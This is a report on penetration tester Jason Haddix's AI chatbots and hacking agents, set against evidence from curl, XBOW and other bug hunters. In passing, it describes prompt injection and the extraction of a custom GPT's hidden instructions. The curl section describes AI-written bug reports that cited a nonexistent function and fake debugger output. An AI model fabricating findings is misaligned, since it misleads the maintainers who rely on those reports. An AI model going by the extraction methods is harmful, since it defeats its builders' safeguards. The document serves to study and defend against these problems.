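# Jason Haddix on using AI for penetration testing and bug hunting

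## Who Jason Haddix is and what he uses AI for

Jason Haddix is a penetration tester and bug hunter who runs Arcanum Information Security, a company that tests other organisations' systems and teaches people how to do it. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and report its weaknesses. Bug hunters do similar work through bug bounties, programmes that pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Since about the end of 2023, Haddix has built AI tools for both kinds of work, first chatbots and later agents. He has published some of them, teaches paid classes on building them, and writes about them in his newsletter, Executive Offense.

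The tools use large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and can read and write prose and code. Haddix told South in *Hackers Cracked AI Security*, a podcast interview from around the turn of 2026, that most of Arcanum's penetration tests were still manual and that AI helped with perhaps 20 or 30% of the work, much as earlier scanning tools had. This was his rough estimate, and he expected the share to grow.

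This report covers tools that use AI to look for flaws in ordinary software, but Haddix also tests AI systems themselves. The two are easy to confuse because he discusses them together. He told South that tests of AI systems had been Arcanum's biggest consulting service for a year. One client had added a chat feature to a web application, and the application streamed every user's conversation to every other user's browser, where anyone could read it using the developer tools. Other cases involve prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text a model reads to make it do something its owner never intended. He teaches that subject in a separate class, *Attacking AI*.

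### Career

Haddix learned about web flaws from hackers on an online forum. In 2003 or 2004 he took a city college elective on ethical hacking, where the instructor told him that people did this legally for a living. At the time he had a low-level IT job, running cable and fixing printers. After pestering the company's security staff about holes in its websites, he moved into their group. He then went to a consultancy in Southern California whose clients included many banks.

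A 2025 speaker biography from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists these jobs for Haddix: lead penetration tester at Redspin; director of penetration testing at HP; head of trust, security and operations at Bugcrowd; then chief information security officer (CISO) at the game company Ubisoft and at Buddobot. At HP he tested Fortune 100 companies. He also hunted bugs in his own time, and Dark Reading's *Jason Haddix* ranks him first on Bugcrowd's leaderboard for 2014. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, hired him from its own crowd of researchers as director of technical operations (Bugcrowd, 2015).

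Haddix's years at Bugcrowd are probably the most relevant to what he now says about AI. His team triaged incoming reports, deciding which described real flaws and how serious they were. InfoconDB's *Jason Haddix*, a biography from that period, credits the team with more than 15,000 vulnerabilities in a single year. Anyone who does this work for long sees many false positives, which are reports of flaws that don't exist.

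Haddix spent three and a half years at Ubisoft from July 2019, where he was responsible for fixing security flaws as well as finding them. He told DomainTools' *Playing Defense* (2024) that he could do the big CISO job but didn't much like it. He spent 2023 at Buddobot to get back into offensive work, then started Arcanum in January 2024 after his wife Julia and his friend Daniel Miessler, a former HP colleague, pushed him to. By the time of the South interview, the business was about half consulting and half training, with six classes.

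He still runs Arcanum. In *Team Arcanum*, an August 2026 issue of the newsletter, Bonner, the company's lead security engineer, describes him sprinting between stages at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. The OWASP biography ranks him 57th on Bugcrowd's all-time leaderboard and lists him as field CISO for the security firm Flare, but the copy of his CV on the recruiting site Stackforce, *Jason Haddix*, shows that part-time job ending in November 2025. His authority, then, is in web testing and running security teams, but he told South that he would never consider himself an expert on AI because the field changes every week.

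### The Bug Hunter's Methodology

Haddix's AI tools draw on a manual practice he had been writing down for about a decade. The Bug Hunter's Methodology began as a conference talk (Handelman (2020), in *DEF CON 28 Safe Mode Red Team Village*, reposted one version). It outgrew that format and then a workshop, and is now a two-day Arcanum class. He built it because bug hunters were using techniques that ordinary penetration testers had not picked up, especially against client-side code, which runs in the visitor's browser.

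The syllabus on the class's sales page, *The Bug Hunter's Methodology (TBHM)*, starts with finding everything a company has on the internet and then turns to individual applications. For these, Haddix has the tester answer what he calls the big questions: how the application passes data around, how it refers to its users, whether it has different levels of user, and whether other researchers have found flaws in it before. He adds a heat map of places where bugs tend to cluster, such as upload functions and account settings.

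None of this requires AI, but written questions and checklists are much easier to give to a language model than knowledge an expert hasn't written down. Haddix more or less gave his to one. He told South that parts of the methodology used to be completely manual and that AI had let him automate some of them. In Executive Offense's *The Autonomous Offense Era*, he similarly describes a number of new security tools as experienced testers' workflows put into AI systems.

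### A test from start to finish

Before a test begins, the client and tester agree on its scope, which covers the systems the tester may touch, the methods allowed and the timing. In most of Haddix's social engineering work, for example, fake messages about bonuses or pay were off limits. An LLM can read the client's documents and draft a threat model, a list of who might attack the system and how. This helps the client and tester decide where to spend their time, but the client still has to give permission.

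The next step is reconnaissance, in which the tester maps what the target exposes. Large companies lose track of servers, particularly those that came with an acquisition, and forgotten servers are often badly maintained. Much of this work is collecting names and guessing more from the pattern, which suits a language model well. The syllabus for Haddix's class on using AI in security work, *Red, Blue, Purple AI 2.0*, includes chatbots for tracing acquisitions and working on subdomains, the separate addresses under a company's main one.

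In the analysis stage, the tester studies each application for flaws, which involves a lot of reading. Websites ship their JavaScript compressed and without meaningful names, and Haddix told South that many testers who trained on older, server-side bugs are not equipped to analyse it. He said the group in one of his classes built a bot in about two days that analyses large chunks of JavaScript, plus a browser extension that gathers a page's scripts with one click.

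Many flaws do not look like mistakes in the code. An insecure direct object reference (IDOR), for example, lets a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request. A customer of an online shop might open an invoice at an address ending in 1041, change the number to 1042, and see a stranger's invoice. This happens because the server checked that the customer had logged in but did not check whose invoice it was.

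How a tester finds a missing ownership check depends on what the client provides. In source-assisted testing, the tester has the program's source code and can look for the place where the check ought to be. In black-box testing, the tester has only the running system and has to infer that the check is missing from how the system responds. In practice, this is done with two test accounts so that no real customer's data is involved. The distinction matters for AI because a model can read very large amounts of source code as text, while testing a running application requires logging in, clicking through it and keeping it in a usable state.

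The tester then has to confirm the flaw by reproducing it and working out what harm it could do. An LLM can compare two responses or suggest an innocent explanation, but it often doesn't know what the application is supposed to do. If address 1042 had led to a product page instead of an invoice, the request would have looked identical, but changing the number would have exposed nothing, because product pages are meant to be public.

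The last step is the report, which describes the flaw and its severity and gives the steps to reproduce and fix it. An LLM can help write the report, but it can make a false finding read as smoothly as a true one. In his February 2026 issue, Haddix reported that curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, was ending its bug bounty programme after a flood of worthless AI-generated reports. He wrote that bug hunters who submit AI output without human review are part of the problem.

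### Chatbots and agents

At any of these stages the model can either advise, as a chatbot does, or act. Haddix's early tools were custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with fixed instructions and reference material for one purpose. In the shop example, the tester would paste the invoice request into the chat, the bot would suggest checking the number, and the tester would send the altered request and report the result back to the bot.

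An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. It would send the altered request itself, read the response and choose the next step. Haddix calls an agent for security testing a hack bot.

In Executive Offense's *Killer Agent Framework features* he sets out sixteen things that make an agent useful, starting with access to the command line, through which it can run nearly any program that a person could. He also recommends having it use those programs in preference to reasoning things out. Ask a model how many files a folder contains and it may guess; have it run a command and the count is exact. Three more of the features come up constantly in his writing:

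- A skill is a text file of instructions that gives an agent a new ability without new program code. Changing what the agent does becomes a matter of editing the file.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools and services. A developer writes the connection to a database, say, once, and every compatible agent can use it.
- Context engineering means choosing and arranging the information a model gets so that it does a task well. For a security test that could include the agreed scope and a note of which data the client means to be public.

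PortSwigger, which makes the web-testing program Burp Suite, has come to a similar view about tools. The company reports in *From capable AI models to trusted security testing* that agents can write their own requests and scripts, but that rebuilding the basic machinery for every test is expensive and fragile. Logins and browser behaviour are among the things that go wrong. PortSwigger sells this machinery, but the difficulty it describes is real for black-box testing.

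Agents are riskier than chatbots because they act, so a bad decision can affect a client's live system rather than just waste a tester's time. Haddix therefore wants the agent's owner to decide in advance how much it may do without asking. It might need approval for every step, only for sensitive ones, or for none, and he thinks the setting should differ from tool to tool. He also wants the agent sandboxed, with network access off by default and everything logged.

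His larger claim in that issue is that these features matter more than which model is smarter, a question he calls a distraction. He gives examples but no comparison, and within weeks a case emerged that didn't fit the claim well.

### From custom GPTs to Mythos

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it at first released only to selected organisations, including Microsoft and Google, because of its skill at finding software flaws. Within days, Mogull (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* about a "Vulnpocalypse", in which models discover and exploit unknown flaws faster than anyone can patch them. Haddix had been working with LLMs for more than two years by then.

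- **November 2023:** Haddix creates a custom GPT for security testers, later the Arcanum Appsec Bot. The date comes from a third-party directory, *SecGPT*, which now marks the bot as removed or inactive, so it deserves some caution.
- **November 2024:** By now he is teaching Red, Blue, Purple AI. He tells DomainTools that AI can "scale your security people instead of replace them".
- **11 February 2026:** He writes about agents that run security tools, and opens advance orders for a class on building hack bots.
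- **27 February 2026:** He releases a skill for tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary security incident. Executive Offense's *Jason Haddix*, the newsletter's list of his posts, has the date.
- **16 March 2026:** He publishes the sixteen agent features.
- **8 May 2026:** He responds to Mythos in Executive Offense's *Security in a post-Mythos world*.
- **August 2026:** He gives a talk called Building Hackbots three times at DEF CON, and publishes an essay disputing the idea that AI has finished security as a profession.
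- **22 and 24 September 2026:** Arcanum schedules a live run of Attacking AI.

### What he sells

Haddix earns money teaching the subject he writes about. The Bug Hunter's Methodology class costs $1,000, and Red, Blue, Purple AI and Attacking AI cost $2,000 each. The February issue that presents agents as a turning point for security testing also advertises his hack bot class.

The newsletter also carries advertising from security vendors. In 2026, Tines, Prophet Security, Push Security and Varonis bought space in issues about AI or his talks on it. He has a closer connection with XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing. He recommended its blog and webinar in February, and he sat on a conference panel that the company turned into a paper, *The Next Six Months of Offensive Security*. His May issue on Mythos came out of a live session with an XBOW researcher and ends with thanks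 to the company. In August he gave a fireside chat at an event that XBOW hosted with another vendor. None of this is evidence that XBOW pays him, but he is not a disinterested judge of whether such products work.

Haddix's business gives him reasons both to promote AI and to say that skilled people remain necessary. He sells classes on AI tools, but he also sells tests by human experts and training for people who want to become experts. His claim that AI helps with a fifth or a third of a test suits both interests very well. His enthusiasm and his reassurance therefore both need some outside support, and he is probably most believable when he describes his own tools going wrong.

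## The chatbots he published for code analysis and report writing

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs on 6 November 2023, and Haddix seems to have built one for security testers within weeks. The builder doesn't need to program, but writes instructions in ordinary English, attaches any reference files, and decides whether the bot may browse the web or run code.

A custom GPT doesn't change the underlying model. It saves the user from writing a good prompt, and attached files can supply facts the model never learned, but if the plain model can't work out a flaw, the custom version usually can't either. When OpenAI replaces the model, the bots built on it may get better or worse even if their builders change nothing. The instructions are also hard to keep secret. Shadow AI, a security newsletter whose writer built several custom GPTs, reported that there was no easy way to stop a user from tricking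 one into revealing them.

A user called mhio has published an imitation of Haddix's bot, *Arcanum*, for people who run models on their own computers. Its instructions tell the model that it is a cutting-edge security expert who helps ethical testers, tell it to take a deep breath, and promise it a giant bonus for good work. Prompt writers often added such encouragement at the time because it seemed to improve answers. Haddix's own wording may be quite different.

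### Arcanum Cyber Security Bot

The bot has had at least three names: SecGPT, Arcanum Appsec Bot and Arcanum Cyber Security Bot. The *SecGPT* directory entry describes it as a "conversation buddy" for use during a test or while learning. The user types a question or pastes in code, and the bot replies with an explanation, a list or more code.

The entry also has three sample prompts. One asks the bot to search a piece of JavaScript for addresses on the server, useful parameters and secrets, such as passwords, that a developer left in by mistake. The other two are about cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another user's browser. One asks which functions in a modern web framework tend to allow it, and the other asks for help demonstrating a suspected case in an authorised test.

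Haddix described a more modest use on The Phillip Wylie Show, a security podcast, in January 2024. He said he treated the bot like a colleague he could ask "dumb pen test questions" when he didn't know how some technology worked. Testers regularly meet unfamiliar products, and a roughly right answer is often enough to get started. They can also check it fairly easily against the product's documentation.

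On 21 March 2024, he was a guest on *Episode 63* of the Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast. The episode covered changes to his methodology, new reconnaissance techniques and, in its last part, ways to bring AI into a hunter's workflow. The show notes add "or target list", since AI products were also becoming something to test. By December he was back on the show to talk about small agents.

It's unclear whether the bot is still available. The directory's inactive listing uses the old name and records an update in August 2024. The description of The Security Repo's podcast episode *Improving Your Security by Leveraging AI* links to a ChatGPT address under the name Arcanum Cyber Security Bot. Arcanum Information Security has a GitHub page, but none of the three projects pinned there is a chatbot. A custom GPT is hosted by OpenAI and doesn't need a code repository, but without one outsiders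 can't easily see what Haddix changed between versions.

### The Juice Shop trial

Nine months before Haddix's bot appeared, Anley (2023), a researcher at the security consultancy NCC Group, advised against using ChatGPT to look for flaws in code, writing in *Security Code Review With ChatGPT* that it didn't really work, "although you might be fooled into thinking it does". A favourable trial of a code-reading bot is therefore reliable only if the testers can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones.

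Black Hills Infosec's *Augmenting Penetration Testing Methodology with Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial of the bot by Craig, a former software developer who has done penetration tests for the company since 2018. He tried it on Juice Shop, OWASP's deliberately flawed web shop for people to practise on.

Craig first pasted the shop's entire main JavaScript file into the chat, but it was too large. He ran the file through a formatter to make it readable, then submitted it in pieces. The bot listed API endpoints (the addresses where a page's scripts ask the server for data) and tried to document them. Testers want this list because it can reveal functions that no visible button leads to. Craig thought the time saved on this step alone was hugely valuable.

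The bot then suggested lines of attack and some defensive fixes, followed by sample exploits, settings for Burp Suite and scripts to automate the attacks. Craig wrote that he would normally have left the chat around this point to try things himself, but he kept saying yes to see what else it would offer. Eventually the replies covered cloud attacks and what an intruder does after breaking in, which had nothing to do with the file.

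Craig found the bot helpful and easy to use. That is believable for the endpoint list, because pulling addresses out of a long file is tedious for a person and a tester can check each one against the code. The rest of the trial is much weaker evidence. Craig doesn't report running the exploits, and he doesn't say how many endpoints the bot missed or how many of its suggested flaws didn't exist. He also didn't give the same file to plain ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show what Haddix's instructions contributed.

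The choice of application is a bigger problem. The bot identified it as Juice Shop, which is vulnerable on purpose, after finding hacking-tutorial text in the code. Juice Shop's source code and many written solutions are on the public web, so they could easily have been in the model's training data. The bot could then have listed the well-known flaws without analysing the code. A client's private application has no published solutions. A better trial would use unpublished code with known flaws and count the flaws the bot found, missed and made up.

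The size limit is probably the most dated part of the trial, since newer models can take in far more text at once. It mattered for this kind of work, where a piece of code may look unsafe only because the check that protects it is in another piece.

### Sending client data to a chatbot

Using Juice Shop also meant there was no client to protect. Craig warns testers not to send customer information to remote LLMs and tells them to use models on their own premises for real penetration tests. A custom GPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so a tester who follows this advice can't paste a client's private code into Haddix's bot. The tester could still ask general questions of the kind Haddix described to Wylie, as long as they don't identify the client.

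Shadow AI describes switching off a setting that let OpenAI use conversations with a custom GPT to improve its models. This keeps the conversations out of training, but the text still leaves the tester's computer. Running an imitation like mhio's on a local model avoids this, though local models are usually weaker.

How much this matters depends on what the tester pastes. Any visitor can already download the JavaScript on a site's public pages. Server code is normally private, and a response from a logged-in account may contain real people's data. The finished report is perhaps the worst thing to leak, because it shows exactly where an unfixed flaw is.

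### Bounty Plz

Haddix's other bot, Bounty Plz, writes that report. *Super-charging Bug Bounty Hunting with the Power of AI* (Lampere, 2025) describes it as one of many GPTs by Haddix in ChatGPT's public catalogue. It was there by January 2025, but its release date and present status are unclear. Lampere is a penetration tester writing for Ethiack, a company that sells automated testing.

In his example, the user gives the bot a host name, the address of a profile page and the type of flaw, an IDOR. The bot turns this into a titled report that describes the flaw, its impact and a general fix. It also assigns the flaw a category and a score under CVSS, a common system that rates severity from 0 to 10. The headings are sensible, and Haddix had previously managed a team whose job was to read such reports.

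The example prompt doesn't include the request the hunter sent, the response that came back, or anything about whose data it exposed, so the bot has to guess at the harm. The profile page might show a stranger's home address or only a username that the site already publishes, but the report gets a confident paragraph on impact either way. Lampere tells hunters to review the text before submitting it because all LLMs sometimes hallucinate, but proofreading won't catch a wrong guess about the harm, so the hunter has to check the report against the evidence.

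In *Episode 102* of Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast (19 December 2024), Haddix and the host discussed AI report writing and the importance of contextual knowledge. The bounty platform YesWeHack has since built a stricter tool, a plugin for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. According to YesWeHack's *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with Claude Code*, the plugin applies standing rules against inventing facts about the target and describing theoretical impact, but doesn't look for bugs.

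### curl and AI-written reports

Haddix was referring to unchecked reports when he wrote about curl in Executive Offense in February 2026. He called the end of its bug bounty "a canary in the coal mine" and said AI slop, meaning worthless machine-made content, was making good reports harder to pick out across the industry.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator and lead developer, had been complaining about this for some time. In May 2025 he wrote, in a post the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that curl had still not seen one valid security report made with AI help. That month someone reported a supposed exploit in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, recounts from a talk by Stenberg that the report came with a demonstration and debugger output. But the report named a function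 that did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, and that this had fallen to one in 20 or 30. He suspected that money was the cause, since curl paid from $500 for a minor flaw up to $10,000 for a critical one. He tried making reporters declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them in public, but the bad reports kept coming. The bounty ended at the end of January. In the same talk, though, Stenberg said that AI tools had helped him find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed, with a person deciding which findings were real.

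At the same time, the curl project moved its security reports to GitHub, a decision Stenberg (2026) soon called a mistake in *curl security moves again*. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, which had hosted the bounty, but still paid nothing for reports. The number of reports had dropped substantially by then, but it later rose again.

By 22 April, slop was no longer a problem, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The daily.dev summary, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at about 15 or 16%, close to the earlier one in six, while the number of reports had doubled again. In May, Stenberg said in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and his wife had begun to worry about his working hours.

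Better AI tools seem a likelier reason for the improvement in curl's reports than anything curl did. Stenberg polled other maintainers and heard of the same trend at dozens of projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. Ending the bounty may have put off some people who were only after money, but it can't explain why the reports that kept coming got better.

In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. He said the reports were typically accurate, and the difficulty now was dealing with them all. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where more volunteers can help. Attackers can read those reports too, but Stenberg accepts that risk in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) because the maintainers are overloaded.

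A batch that arrived in November gives a good idea of what the maintainers have to sort through. curl had signed up for a scanning service run by Anthropic, which sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

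The last of these recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the reported flaw. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix. Stenberg judged the reports to be high quality but said they far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. The curl project had also raised its threshold for the lowest severity level, which reduced the number of confirmed vulnerabilities.

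Haddix's advice about human review has held up, although the reason for it has partly changed. In February, reviewers mainly had to catch things the AI had made up. At curl, they now more often have to decide whether a real bug matters for security and explain it briefly. Stenberg says that AI, like human reporters, is still bad at judging whether a bug matters, and that it always uses too many words. Under curl's policy, people should write in their own voice and not paste in massive AI-generated explanations.

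This is a problem for a bot like Bounty Plz, which writes the explanation and rates the severity. The curl project even discourages CVSS scores in its own vulnerability records. Stenberg does praise the working code in recent AI-assisted reports that reproduces the problem, but nobody can write that code from just a host name and the type of flaw.

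## His case for agents that run security tools

On 11 February 2026, Haddix wrote in Executive Offense that offensive security tools had reached an inflection point, and that releases in the previous few weeks had changed how he and others approach testing. Unlike his chatbots, the new tools could carry out parts of a test themselves.

His case for agents rests on two of the five tools he described, an agent made by XBOW and an extension for Burp Suite. The other three have little to do with this argument. Julius and Augustus, from the security firm Praetorian, identify and attack AI models, and NOVA, by Thomas Roccia of Microsoft, detects suspicious prompts.

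### XBOW's access-control traces

A trace is a record of an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Tales from the Trace* (Losada Pita, 2026) presents two traces from XBOW's tests of Spree, an open-source program for running online shops. In each, the agent found a previously unknown IDOR, or missing ownership check. Spree's maintainers have since fixed both.

In one trace, the agent opened an account page looking for personal data and found only password fields, so it looked elsewhere. After running into server errors, it used screenshots to find the right link. When the server refused its request for another customer's address, the agent tried again without being logged in and got the address. Losada Pita writes that a standard tool might have stopped at the refusal.

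In the other trace, the agent created two shopping carts, one for a pretend victim and one for a pretend attacker. It put an address in the victim's cart, then read it from the attacker's. Human testers use two accounts in the same way. In a follow-up that May, XBOW (2026) explained that the method also establishes whose data was read, which older scanners can't do.

The traces are good evidence that an agent can find this kind of flaw, but XBOW sells the agent and chose which traces to publish. Losada Pita doesn't say how many other attempts failed or produced false positives. According to *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, the code-scanning company Semgrep had earlier found, in its first study, that 78% of the IDORs Claude reported were false positives.

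XBOW deals with this by leaving the final check to ordinary code, which applies the same test every time. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW warned people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

### The Burp extension

Burp Suite sits between a tester's browser and a website. It records the traffic and lets the tester change and resend requests. The burp-ai-agent extension, by the developer six2dez, uses MCP to give a model access to these functions. Haddix wrote that the model could then look through the map of a site, send test requests and verify suspected flaws on its own, leaving the tester to work on odd cases that need intuition.

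The extension can connect to models from several companies, or to Ollama, a program for running models on the tester's own computer. A local model has an advantage over Haddix's custom GPTs because the client's traffic doesn't have to go to an AI company. Haddix gives no results from using the extension, so this example shows that a model can operate a professional tool, but not how well.

### The course and what fails

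In the same issue, Haddix opened advance orders for his course Building Hack Bots with Claude Code. He said it would teach what he had learned from building bots for real engagements, including what fails "(a lot)". The course was due in the middle of the second quarter of 2026, but no post title in Executive Offense's *Archive* (2026) up to 31 July announces its release, so it's unclear whether it came out. Its exact contents are also unclear because the February announcement has no syllabus.

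His talk Building Hackbots gives some idea of what he teaches. *Arcanum At Camp* (Haddix, 2026) lists it in three of DEF CON's villages, the convention's themed areas. An attendee, Faile (2026), reports in *DEF CON 34* that Haddix and Bonner compared single-task bots with multi-stage ones, then built a bot live. They also showed where AI speeds up reconnaissance and where it "falls flat if you are not careful".

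In Executive Offense's *Building AI Hackbots, Part 1*, which was online by October 2025, he was more specific about the failures. Agents with a broad job make things up and waste tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Haddix therefore gives each agent one task, or sometimes only part of what a human would consider one task. For SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's input alter a database query, he recommends a separate agent for each of three variants. Each agent gets its own set of cleaned-up bug reports and examples.

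Ordinary scripts do the repetitive work, such as scanning for open ports, and the model interprets the results. Haddix wants a kill switch for agents that run too long, because they cost more and start to hallucinate. He also warns that over-engineered systems fail because of their own complexity.

His bot had earned bounties by then, but he doesn't say how many. He sometimes had to stop it and point it towards a function whose name looked promising. Some of his best agents also relied on unpublished knowledge he had built up over the years, such as a list of weaknesses in the business software ServiceNow. A buyer of the course could copy his setup but might not have that knowledge.

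### The sixteen features

Haddix's March list in Executive Offense covers useful agents in general, including ones that send a morning briefing or watch an inbox. The sixteen features fall into roughly five groups:

| Function | Feature | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | Command line | Access to nearly any existing program |
| | Sub-agents | Helpers that work in parallel, so one failure doesn't stop the others |
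| | Skills | New abilities from a text file |
| | MCP | Connections to outside tools and services |
| | Cross-model portability | A different model for each task, such as a cheap one for summaries |
| | Unified coding workspace | Code, command line and agent in one window |
| Remembering | Memory | Decisions and lessons that last beyond one session |
| | Context engineering | Background knowledge and standing instructions |
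| | Hooks | Automatic steps at set moments, such as loading notes when a session starts |
| Working unattended | Scheduling | Jobs that start without anyone asking |
| | Autorun | Jobs with many steps and no need for approval at each one |
| | Research loops | Repeated passes, each looking for gaps in the last |
| | Multi-channel delivery | Results sent through Slack, Telegram and similar services |
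| Accuracy | Code before reasoning | Exact answers from a program where a model might guess |
| | Program of thought | A method for solving problems, with pass-or-fail tests of success |
| Restraint | Sandboxing and security | Limits on tools, human approval for risky actions, and audit logs |

Memory is on the list because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a long job reaches that limit, the agent software summarises the earlier work and loses details. Haddix says a complex security analysis can exceed 200,000 tokens, and he considers a memory system mandatory for any project that matters. He thinks scheduling is the feature people most overlook.

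Only one of the sixteen is mainly about restraint, although hooks can enforce security policies and autorun can include approval settings. A penetration tester would probably care more about restraint, since an agent that goes outside the agreed scope is testing a system without permission.

A skill can be quite small. On 27 February, Haddix (2026), in *Release*, gave away one for tabletop exercises that consists of a text file and a script that turns the agent's research into web pages. From a short description of an attack, such as ransomware on the developers' network, it produces a full guide for the person running the exercise and a spoiler-free version for participants. It also makes fake logs and emails to show during the session. The skill helps a company rehearse for an attack but doesn't look for flaws.

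### An illustration: one reconnaissance job

In an invented example, a retailer hires a tester to map everything it exposes to the internet, including the systems of two small companies it has bought. The tester puts the agreed scope into the agent's context and loads a skill that explains how to do reconnaissance. One sub-agent reads public records about the acquisitions while another collects subdomains with ordinary command-line programs. A cheap model sorts the results, and a script removes the duplicates because a model might lose a few names.

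Before any command runs, a hook compares the target with the scope and blocks anything outside it. The agent may look up names freely but needs the tester's approval before touching a login page. The sandbox limits which tools it can use, and a log records every command.

The job runs every Sunday night. It succeeds if every name on the list has either a confirmed owner or a note that the server is dead, and the agent rechecks any name that has neither. On Monday morning the tester gets a message about three new servers, which the agent has already added to the client's inventory through MCP.

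One of the three servers belongs to a warehouse business that the retailer gained through an acquisition and sold last year. The server's name still matches the pattern in the scope, so the hook doesn't block it, and any further testing would target another company's machine. Someone at the retailer has to spot the mistake. The tester then corrects the scope, and the agent's memory keeps the correction for the following week.

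### Whether the features matter more than the model

The best case for Haddix's view that the choice of model is a distraction comes from *The Bug Bounty Singularity* (2026), by Joseph Thacker, a bug hunter, and JD, a full-time cardiologist who also hunts bugs. They describe a hack bot that they credit with finding 126 vulnerabilities in five months. JD has some connection to Haddix, who suggested before DEF CON that JD might show some bugs at Arcanum's meetup.

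The two men had already found real bugs using agents on their own computers, where they steered the agents constantly. They moved the same skills to a bot in the cloud and left it running for eight hours. It used a quarter of their tokens and filled a dashboard with mostly worthless reports. They began recording everything the bot did and saw that it often gave up on a target after about twenty minutes.

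A loop that turned each result into new tasks kept the bot working for hours, even on targets where there was almost nothing to find, so they added a supervising agent to decide when a target was worth more time.

About 80% of the findings were still false. Thacker and JD built a separate validation bot whose only job was to disprove them, which brought the figure down to about 60%. If the bot kept every real finding, it removed about 50 of every 100 findings, leaving a human to review 20 real ones and 30 false ones.

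Logging in was the last big problem. At one point, trying to get the bot into accounts used 80% of the tokens. Once a separate agent kept it logged in, the serious findings "started pouring in". JD says the biggest jump in quality came from this, not from "a smarter model or a better skill".

This supports Haddix fairly well, and PentesterLab (2026) also presented the project as different from the usual story of models getting smarter. But JD writes in the same account that Claude 4.6 "changed everything". Agents had sped up the two men's work before its release, but afterwards the agents began finding bugs independently. The better model made the bot practical, and the features then improved it.

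Haddix's list of sixteen also doesn't quite match the fixes that helped most. It omits reliable logins. He recommends that agents attack their own proposals and that a fresh evaluator review each research pass, but he doesn't list a separate validator.

Of the 126 reports, 77 were accepted, in progress or still under review, 35 duplicated someone else's report, and 14 were informative or not applicable. Thacker and JD get their headline figure of 89% by counting the first two groups as confirmed, but reports under review aren't confirmed yet. They also describe this figure as the accuracy of a system they can point at a target and leave unattended. That is hard to reconcile with a 60% false-positive rate after validation, unless someone picked out the good findings before submitting them.

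They say it had become possible to spend hundreds of dollars on tokens and find thousands in bounties, but they don't give their total costs or earnings. tl;dr sec's *Harnessing Harnesses, Generate Decoy Environments, Bug Bounty Singularity* (2026) raises the question of how many top researchers have bots that make a profit. In an earlier newsletter, Thacker had defined the "hackbot singularity" as the moment when a bot costs less to run than it earns, and their claim can't be checked against that definition without the totals.

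XBOW's evaluation of Mythos comes closer to a controlled comparison, and the differences it found between models are hard to dismiss as a distraction. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) tested different models inside XBOW's system, using open-source applications frozen at versions with known flaws. Each agent had 80 actions, such as running a script, and passed only if it demonstrated a working exploit. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, so if Opus had missed 50, Mythos would have missed 29. When both models also had the source code, the reduction was 55%.

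Removing access to the running website hurt the agent's results more than removing the source code, even though the code alone contained enough information to find every flaw in the test. Anthropic had said Mythos would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and Ziegler found that giving GPT-5.5 more time was often the better use of the money. This fits Haddix's advice to match the model to the task.

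Ziegler also asked the models to judge whether scripts were safe to run against a client's site. Mythos was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model for which XBOW had tuned the prompts. Mythos tended to apply the rules literally and miss their purpose. It was better at finding flaws but worse at recognising dangerous commands, which is a strong argument for the approvals and sandboxing on Haddix's list.

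XBOW sells the kind of system it was testing, and Ziegler ends by inviting readers to ask for a demonstration. His conclusion that Mythos needs the right software around it is also the company's sales pitch. XBOW has a less obvious interest in the 42% figure, which reflects well on someone else's model, although Anthropic had given XBOW early access.

Haddix had reported some contrary evidence himself less than three weeks before he published the list, when he wrote about the tabletop skill that "Model does really matter sometimes". The skill worked wonderfully with Claude Opus 4.5. With MiniMax M2.5, the formatting and research were weaker but still usable with extra prompting.

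His claim is too strong as a general statement about agents, but it works better as advice to competing testers. These testers can usually rent the same models, so much of the difference between them will come from what they build around the model. Mythos was an exception that spring because most testers couldn't get access to it.

### Training beginners

Haddix's agents depend on experience, and he worries about how newcomers will gain it. In the May issue of Executive Offense, he wrote that AI will handle many of the simple findings that junior testers used to learn from, so the bar for a first job will rise. He warned senior testers that they would damage the profession if they ran ten agents in place of a team and stopped mentoring.

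He proposes journeyman programmes, in which beginners work alongside experienced testers, watch how they guide the AI and learn why they choose one method over another. This would pass on the kind of knowledge that went into his ServiceNow agent. He doesn't say who would pay for the programmes, and a company whose agents already do the simple work has less reason to hire beginners.

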